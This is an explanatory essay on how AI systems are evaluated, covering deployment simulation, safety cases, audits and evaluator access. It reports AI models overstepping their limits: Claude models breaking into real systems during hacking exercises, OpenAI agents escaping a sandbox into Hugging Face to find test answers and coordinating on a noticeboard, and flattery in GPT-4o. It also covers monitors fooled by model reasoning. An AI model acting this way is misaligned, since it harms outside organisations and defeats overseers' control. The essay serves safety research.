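Outside evaluators do not have access to OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to have their conversations published. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

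These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. They also picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is surprisingly good, given that the conversations are two years older and began with much weaker models. Outside evaluators also lack access to the model's written reasoning. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

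An outsider could therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common and compare models from different companies on the same conversations. It is uncertain how well this works beyond OpenAI, because both WildChat and the real conversations came from ChatGPT users.

The retailer is better placed than most outsiders because it has its own customers' messages. It should still check whether its contract with the model's provider allows testing. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law school that nearly signed an AI product licence that prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The school had the clause removed after last-minute negotiations.

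### Why developers still need stress tests

Deployment simulation estimates how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, which tests built from difficult prompts cannot do. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of challenging prompts about hate but produced hateful content in 0.038% of real replies, a rate about 400 times lower. OpenAI warns in a system card that error rates on deliberately difficult conversations do not represent average traffic.

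Difficult prompts are useful because they test cases that are rare in ordinary traffic. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but it would happen about every ten days on a service with a million conversations a day. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling, much as Angell and colleagues did for single requests.

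Even that correction would not help with dangers that have no precedent in the sample. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, few people will have asked the predecessor to do it, and those who did may have given up after one refusal or useless answer. Williams and colleagues therefore want developers to keep using red-teaming and targeted tests for rare, severe harms. Unlike random sampling, these methods require someone to imagine the danger in advance.

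## Investigations of incidents that testing did not predict

Sometimes a developer discovers a danger it hadn't imagined only after something goes wrong. It can then review its test results to work out why they didn't reveal the danger, and decide what to test next time. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed reports of such investigations.

### An update that people liked too much

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was overly agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The problem was clear after two days of use, and the company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

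OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated evaluations before the release generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. The main reservations came from experienced staff who had spent time talking to the model, some of whom said it felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the model because it gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the staff's concerns.

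The A/B test was poor evidence of whether the model had become better or more flattering, however many people took part. Users would probably have liked a better model, but they might well have liked a flattering one too, so a good result was about as likely in either case (a likelihood ratio close to 1). OpenAI had also begun training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for this update, and the test's measures included ratings of the same kind, so the test partly checked whether the model had learned to earn the approval that its training rewarded.

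Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to let the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the people who had tried the model. This mistake is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and in its account it did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. If they always found something slightly off, their unease about this one was weak evidence.

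OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. Deployment simulation, which OpenAI developed later, would have tested the new model in the kinds of conversation where flattery does harm, but a grader would still have had to recognise the flattery.

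In an early explanation, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to the combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Retesting each change separately would not have exposed such a fault.

### Four break-ins during safety tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the models were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that had built the exercises.

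In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In four runs of another exercise, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it realised that the system was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the evaluation harness prevented it. It then attacked somebody else's machine, trying to give up seven more times along the way.

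Anthropic's earlier assessments had not suggested anything this severe. In its pre-release evaluation of another model, Opus 5, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk as very low, as it had for Fable 5. Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same behaviour. In a simulated business, for example, Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then produced a justification for it and fixed prices.

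The alignment evaluations had also given a faint warning about Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic trained two versions, one of which practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on the evaluations, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake. More test runs could have shown whether the released version really scored worse, but not whether a small difference in those tests would matter outside them.

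The audits missed the problem because Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The length of the runs probably also mattered, since the incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours and Anthropic is only now adapting its audits to cover thousands of turns. In a later experiment, researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were within the scope of its task. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since then. A test that ended soon after the instructions would therefore have made the model look far more obedient than it was.

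### Searching 481 million transcripts

Nobody outside Anthropic reported these break-ins. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and two days later Anthropic began checking its old test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that had found three of the four incidents by 24 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

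The review missed the fourth incident because it did not include the relevant transcripts. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff came across this set in August while gathering material for METR's planned independent investigation. Reading the 141,006 runs in the review more carefully would not have revealed the incident.

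Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

People could not have done this by hand. At three minutes each, reading the 9.2 million transcripts would take one person 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work. Because the search covers the whole collection, it also avoids the main weakness of a sample, which is the need to extrapolate. But the scan or the reviewing model may have overlooked something. Finding all four known incidents is mildly reassuring, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also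 knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes further unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October. They took place on outside websites, some of them run by government agencies. In one case, on 18 July, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, and the police called the two-month delay unacceptable. Anthropic judged these cases less severe than some of the earlier ones, so they don't contradict the result of the big search, which didn't rule out other incidents.

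The retailer could use the same method on a smaller scale. Suppose a customer complains that the assistant refused a refund because it counted the 30 days from the order instead of the delivery. At 10,000 refund requests a month, the retailer would have 120,000 conversations from the past year to search. A model could pick out the refusals that mention the deadline, and staff could check those against the delivery dates. The retailer would then know roughly how many customers to repay, which it could not learn from the complaint alone.

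### Two readings of the same transcripts

The transcripts, once found, still had to be interpreted. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had believed they were in a simulation, which was arguably reasonable given what they had been told. Anthropic was also cautiously optimistic because its newest model, the research model, had stopped once it recognised that a target was real.

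By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They pursued the task recklessly, and their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. Anthropic also conceded that it had made overly strong claims about what Claude believed, based only on what Claude had said.

Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had said so about only 1%. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies were answering a direct question, whereas the original model was working on a task and Anthropic had assured it that there was no internet access.

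A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the evidence and measured what the model did. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with clearer signs that the system was real. It said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, yet it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. If it had acted because it sincerely believed the system was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often. It avoided its original route only when told outright that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

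The case for July's optimism also weakened when researchers reran the research model from the moment it had stopped. It stopped again only about 5% of the time, so the original stop was probably luck. In July, Anthropic had warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents, and this result supports that warning.

One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, made much the same mistake as the company's July report. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning does not always help. In the research model's case, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it.

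Other safeguards did better. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run in progress, caught these behaviours reliably, though Anthropic built them after the incidents. The filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth almost at once, because the tasks were described as hacking exercises. This is useful protection for the public, but it does not show that the filters can distinguish a practice target from a real one.

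### Recreating the failure

To find out whether newer models would do the same, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. An AI auditor simulates the model's surroundings and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and another model grades the result. In the first scenario, a model can solve a faulty hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted systems. In the second, a model cannot finish an ordinary coding task without probing or breaking out of its test environment. The third is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

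| Model | Severe harm in the faulty exercise | Tried to leave the test environment | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

In the faulty exercise, severe harm included faking an identity, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system. The two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, are very likely an improvement on Mythos 5, because the gap of about 50 points is too large to be chance and both also did better in the second scenario.

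The percentages themselves are much less informative, and Anthropic gives several reasons to be cautious about them. The auditor was trying to provoke harm, so a fixed test would probably produce lower rates. Nobody knows how often real users create these conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions. The results also depend on details of how the auditor works. Mythos 5's rate ranged from 82% to zero across the three scenarios, which is a good reason not to treat any one rate as the model's general tendency to do harm.

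In every run with severe harm, the model had correctly said that its surroundings were at least partly fake. A simulation might not distinguish a model that attacks only what it correctly recognises as fake from one that persuades itself that real systems are fake, as Mythos 5 did in the incident. Only the second kind could do damage in the real world, possibly a great deal. The newer models' remaining 31% and 33% could therefore reflect either a serious fault or an unconvincing test, and Anthropic leaves both possibilities open.

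Anthropic now includes the three scenarios in its standard tests before release. It has also set security requirements for outside companies that test its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. After the incidents, it paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

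### When the test itself is the danger

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review also began as a test of hacking ability. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research network. They were mostly looking for the test's answers. They also left messages for one another on an improvised noticeboard, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

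OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand and considered it sound, but there were warnings that it was not. OpenAI reports that in late May a team saw agents using a noticeboard and reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to the test but decided to let the test continue. More monitoring would have added evidence of a problem, but OpenAI already had some and did not act on it in time.

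OpenAI ran the test without the protections it builds into its products. It left out the filters that block hacking to measure the most its models could do. It also left out the product's automatic review of risky actions, and the harness and instructions behind the 100-fold drop that OpenAI later measured. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence about internal tests than about how ChatGPT behaves when customers use it.

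The investigation also compared the tasks that agents discussed on the noticeboard with the test as a whole, a kind of comparison that is rare in work on incidents. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed. This is much stronger evidence that impossible tasks encourage rule-breaking than an incident that happened to follow an impossible task. Anthropic's cases also support the idea.

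OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It reports that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is encouraging, although monitors tested on a known incident may do worse on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

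### What incidents can and cannot measure

These cases can reveal gaps in testing, but they can't show how often tests miss something. When a test exposes a dangerous fault and the developer fixes it before release, there is no incident to investigate. If OpenAI's evaluations had stopped ten bad updates before the one in April 2025, hardly anyone outside the company would know.

The number of known incidents also depends on who searches for them and whether they disclose what they find. METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It is hard to tell whether 44 is a lot without knowing how many tasks those agents had carried out. Anthropic found its break-ins only because another company's disclosure led it to search. According to The Straits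 Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it. A rise in reported incidents could mean that models are behaving worse, or that companies are searching harder and disclosing more.

Evaluators should also report searches that find nothing, for the same reason. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that any agent had hacked an outsider. If every evaluator published such results with the number of runs searched, researchers could start calculating incident rates.

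Neither the rate of harmful runs in Anthropic's first review nor the rate in the simulated exercise is the probability that a customer's agent will attack somebody. The review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that total mixes several models and includes runs in which the model solved its exercise and looked no further. In the simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs, but that figure covers only one model in a situation designed to tempt it.

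After July 2026, though, nobody could claim that a model told to stay inside a practice network would always do so, whatever its test scores. Incidents are also a good source of new tests. If the retailer adds its twelve failed messages to the benchmark and the assistant later passes them, the retailer has good evidence that those faults are gone, but very little about the next fault. Anthropic expects that its evaluations still have other gaps.

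This account relies largely on what the companies chose to publish about themselves. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, gives them credit for reporting the incidents but points out that nobody outside could have discovered, reproduced or verified them. Outsiders have since gained some access. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts their report. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR an initial eight weeks, with access to further transcripts and permission for staff to share confidential information. Anthropic's own view of the evidence had changed completely in six weeks, which is a good reason to let outsiders examine it too.

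## Safety cases and audits: turning evidence into a decision

An outsider who examines a company's evidence needs to know which claim it supports and why the company thinks so. A safety case is the company's written explanation of both. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Engineers now use it for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

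### A safety case for the refund assistant

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system used in a particular way. The evidence consists of test results, logs, design documents and anything else that bears on the claim. The argument, which is easy to leave out, explains why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rested on evidence with no argument to connect them.

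Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are doubts that would break the argument if they turned out to be justified.

Suppose the retailer's engineers have fixed the twelve failures, written 400 new test messages and seen the assistant pass them all. They claim that it will decide no more than 1% of refund requests wrongly over the next three months. Their argument holds only if all four statements in the table are true. The percentages in the table are the engineers' own judgements.

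| What must be true | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrongly decides no more than 1% of requests like the test messages | 400 new messages with no failures | Many of the messages may be variants of a few situations | 95% |
| The grader marks replies correctly | It caught all 100 bad replies that staff had planted | Real mistakes may be harder to spot | 97% |
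| The test messages resemble real requests | An engineer compared them with 50 customer messages | Some real orders have no delivery date in the database, but every test order has one | 70% |
| The live assistant remains the one they tested | A log of versions and settings | The provider may update the model without notice | 95% |

If the doubts are independent, the engineers can multiply the four figures, which gives 61% confidence in the claim.

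Suppose they generate another 10,000 messages in the same way and the assistant passes them all. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate falls from 0.75% to about 0.03%. Even if this removes all doubt about how the assistant handles such messages, confidence in the claim rises only from 61% to 65%. Confidence in the weakest step, that the tests resemble real use, stays at 70%.

It stays there because all 10,000 test orders have a delivery date. The assistant would pass these tests whether one real order in 10,000 lacked a date or one in ten did, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is 1. If one in ten lacks a date, and the assistant gets a fifth of those orders wrong, those errors alone produce an error rate of 2%, twice what the engineers claimed.

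The engineers could instead replay 400 of last month's requests through the complete assistant and have staff check the decisions. If that raised confidence in the weakest step to 90%, confidence in the claim would rise to 79%. They could also change the system so that any order lacking a delivery date goes to a person, which would remove this doubt without more testing.

### How confident anyone can be in the whole case

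Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did a similar calculation for a published template about cyberattacks. The template's main claim is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because the model lacks the ability to help attackers. They took a fragment with seven parts, all of which had to be true, and found that a developer would have to be 99.3% sure of each part to be 95% sure of the whole.

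They reached this figure in two ways. Multiplying seven confidences of 99.3% gives about 95%, provided the parts are independent. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives 4.9%, which also leaves about 95%. Adding is more cautious, because the overall doubt can't exceed the sum however the doubts are related. For the retailer, adding gives 57% confidence instead of 61%.

Barrett and colleagues suspect that 99.3% would be very hard to reach for any part that depends on a judgement about the future. A full safety case has many more parts, and if 50 parts must all hold, each would need 99.9%. Developers could lower these requirements by supporting the same claim with several different arguments, although the two arguments, or "legs", that Littlewood and Wright studied could share a hidden fault.

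One established way to estimate the individual percentages is the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates and revises them over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models so that an outsider could repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning. This makes the estimates easier to check but not necessarily more accurate, because the models could share errors, as the graders in Kohli's study did. Barrett and colleagues accept that numerical confidence is difficult to establish, but found that trying to estimate it can improve a safety case.

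One reason is that it helps a developer decide which doubts to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking doubts by their effect on confidence and on the logic of the argument, how likely they are to be justified, and how much work they would take to resolve. The retailer would start with the missing delivery dates. They also want people outside the company to look for doubts, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

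A developer can also gain confidence by making a weaker claim. The retailer could be much more confident that its error rate is below 5% than that it is below 1%, but it would then have to decide whether 5% was acceptable.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose that organisations set the confidence they require before looking at the evidence, with a higher threshold for decisions that could do more harm. They imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both measure 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, records every case in which a doctor overrules it, and watches for changes over time. The other let doctors use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. The first hospital can defend its decision to keep using the model, but the second can't tell whether patients are better off than before, and measuring accuracy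 more precisely wouldn't help it find out.

### Evidence that expires

The retailer's evidence also describes the assistant as it was on the day of the tests. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a register that gives each piece of evidence a review date and, where necessary, an expiry date. The register also records the exact system that produced the evidence, including its model, instructions, tools and permissions. For each component, the team states how strongly the evidence depends on it. When a component changes, the team looks up what to do:

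| Dependence on the changed component | Small patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. If the entry is "retest", the team can't use the evidence for new decisions until it repeats the test. A claim whose evidence becomes invalid returns to "unresolved", and whoever authorised the system must reconsider that decision.

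Srivastava's worked example is a refund agent with invented test results. In 3 of 20 tests, a hostile note in the documents it reads makes the agent attempt a refund above its limit. The team then forces 25 such attempts, and none results in a payment. But with only 25 attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.7%, above the 10% maximum the team had set beforehand. The claim that the system blocks these refunds therefore remains unresolved.

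The team adds a separate authorisation check that the model cannot influence, and an independent reviewer forces 60 attempts. Again none succeeds, and the upper limit falls to 6.0%, which is enough to support the claim. The larger number of tests helps here because the sample size was one of the weak points. The agent still gets only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, because nobody has evidence from realistic use that it never completes an unauthorised refund.

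A major model change would invalidate the evidence about blocked refunds, but a small patch to the instructions would not, so the team doesn't have to repeat every test after every change. However, the team must know which components matter. GLM-5.3 did far more harm when Feng and colleagues moved it to another agent harness, and a team that had listed the harness as peripheral would have called only for a review. The method also has no rule for a long series of small patches that together amount to a major change. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions.

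### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire on a mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) explains that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft the crew could not reach. The aircraft had a safety case. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

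The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from Haddon-Cave's review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The summary reposted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* says BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", so the work on most of them was unfinished.

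Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. The 30 years of flying were evidence of safety, but according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

Haddon-Cave saw similar faults in many other military safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists excessive length, obscure language and a failure to focus on the major hazards. These faults are a particular worry for AI because a language model can write a 300-page safety case in an afternoon and fill its appendices with test results. A reader would then have to search all those pages to notice that one delivery date is missing.

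The Nimrod case is strong evidence that years of work and an independent adviser do not guarantee a sound safety case, though one incident can't show how often safety cases fail. Haddon-Cave recommended reforming them. Risktec reports that his review proposed shorter "Risk Cases", and Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea.

### Safety work that cannot change anyone's mind

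Regulators usually assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would have revealed any danger. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, studied what happens when this assumption is false. They define probative blindness as a property of any activity that gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it tells them about real problems.

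They look for three things: somebody carried out a specific safety activity, people expected it to provide new information about safety, and the organisation's beliefs did not change as a result. A good test can also meet the last condition, because beliefs do not change when everyone correctly expected a pass, but a bad result would have changed them.

Rae and Alexander applied this definition to official reports and other documents from four major accidents, so they already knew what had gone wrong. They also distinguish probative blindness from neglect. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded, NASA worked hard to manage safety issues but was very reluctant to believe it had real safety problems.

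Automated tests can stop affecting decisions in this way even when the software works properly. Suppose the retailer's harness runs every night, and whenever a test fails, the engineers assume that the grader made a mistake and release the new version anyway. After a year they would have many results, none of which could have stopped a release. The engineers could guard against this by writing down, before each run, which results would make them postpone the release.

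### The defence of safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has criticised safety cases for AI because he thinks they harm people's reasoning. A company that has to argue for safety may well stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks, provided that engineers begin it early in development and maintain it until the system is retired. They regard a document that merely confirms a decision as "paper safety", a known way of doing safety cases badly.

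They think much of the current work on AI safety cases could fall into this trap, because it concentrates on the release decision and on whether tests of the finished model found anything wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not simply because test planes did not crash. For an AI developer, equivalent decisions would include ones about training, such as removing material that could help someone make a chemical weapon.

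Feakins and colleagues defend the method well, but they concede much of the criticism of how AI developers use it. They also conclude that the usual argument for AI safety cases, that they have worked in other dangerous industries, fails if developers borrow the name without the methods. Long use in those industries is only moderate evidence that safety cases work, since those industries also adopted many other safety measures.

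The retailer's small example supports a more modest defence. Writing down the four statements took perhaps an hour and exposed a gap that 10,000 tests had missed, although somebody still had to know that some orders have no delivery date.

### Early trials and proposed levels of assurance

There is still little field evidence on whether outside assurance makes AI systems safer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure for assessing both how an organisation built a system and how well the system works. The assessor first establishes who was responsible for what at each stage, then interviews those people, from managers to the people the system affects. The assessor compares their answers and documents with a table of good practice and recommends improvements in a final report.

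Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and on a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance, and they also interviewed six experts. They report that the procedure identified problems specific to each system and was usable in both organisations. The results are encouraging but early, because the designers tested their own method on only two systems. They did not try to show that a better development process leads to better outcomes, which would take a long study of many organisations.

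For audits of the largest developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What they can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
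| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, queried from outside, and some internal information | Some mistakes, while relying heavily on the company's statements |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Some of the model's internals, internal documents and staff interviews | More mistakes, including in company practices, but probably not deliberate deception |
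| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to the models and authority to examine any concern | Subtler mistakes and some deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full view of systems, computing hardware and management | Any significant deception |

An unsafe company can still have a high level, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They judged in January 2026 that the two highest levels were not yet feasible. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

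The scheme is a proposal, with no data yet on how many more problems a higher level would uncover. Several of its authors also work for organisations that carry out such assessments. But their reason for auditing whole companies, that an accurate audit of one system can miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company, fits the incidents of 2026 well. An audit of ChatGPT in July could have found its protections in good order and missed the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about testing only the final version of a model shortly before release.

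### What auditors can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model prompts and read its replies, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities of different words. White-box access covers all the model's internals and lets evaluators retrain it, for example to see whether a dangerous ability reappears once its refusals are removed.

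Outside evaluators often get only black-box access and sometimes very little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short even for METR's evaluation of time horizons. Companies have reasons for caution, because deeper access could leak trade secrets or ways around safeguards, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think measures from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements and secure reading rooms, could address most of these concerns.

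Evaluators' access has improved since the summer. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and its voluntary agreement, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

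Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports some of the terms of OpenAI's outside assessments. Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons. OpenAI must approve in advance the models and documents Transluce sees and the researchers it speaks to. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine is not a neutral observer, because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but these terms come largely from the announcements themselves. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's own arrangements will create meaningful oversight.

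These limits affect which problems an assessor can find. If OpenAI selects the interviewees, reassuring interviews are weaker evidence than the same answers from staff Apollo Research picked at random.

### Who pays the auditors

Philanthropists and the AI companies currently provide most of the money for outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's business may come to favour it, perhaps without realising, as happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They also cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

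An evaluator that refuses a company's money is still not fully independent, because the company decides whether the evaluator will see its next model. This gives the evaluator a reason to soften a critical report. NPR describes an imbalance of power between companies and evaluators, who have no uniform rules to rely on.

Insurers could pay for audits instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A regulator could also distribute money from a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy. Brundage and colleagues find these options promising but recommend none of them yet, because little evidence shows how well they work. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, so changing who pays would probably not be enough without also changing what auditors do.

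### Why access is not yet evidence

The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in had far more material than they could read. According to Mother Jones, their report acknowledged that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Access to more transcripts therefore produced more automated analysis, which somebody then had to check.

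An assessor can use limited time better by starting with a specific claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims and publish what they find. If a developer claims that it monitors every internal agent, finding one unmonitored agent disproves the claim. An evaluator who picks 300 agents at random and finds them all monitored can be fairly sure that at least 99% are. Nobody can test a claim like "We gave evaluators deep access" this way. Apollo Research is one of OpenAI's assessors and would benefit if its approach became standard, but the approach also makes assessors' work easier for others to judge.

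Likewise, an auditor with a password to every one of the retailer's databases has no evidence about refunds until they check a random sample of refusals against the delivery dates.

### Do evaluations mainly help the companies?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think that outside evaluations do more harm than good. A company can advertise its partnership with respected evaluators while controlling their access, and it may have no duty to act on what they find. Many evaluators used to work for the companies they now assess. Their work also uses money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for binding laws.

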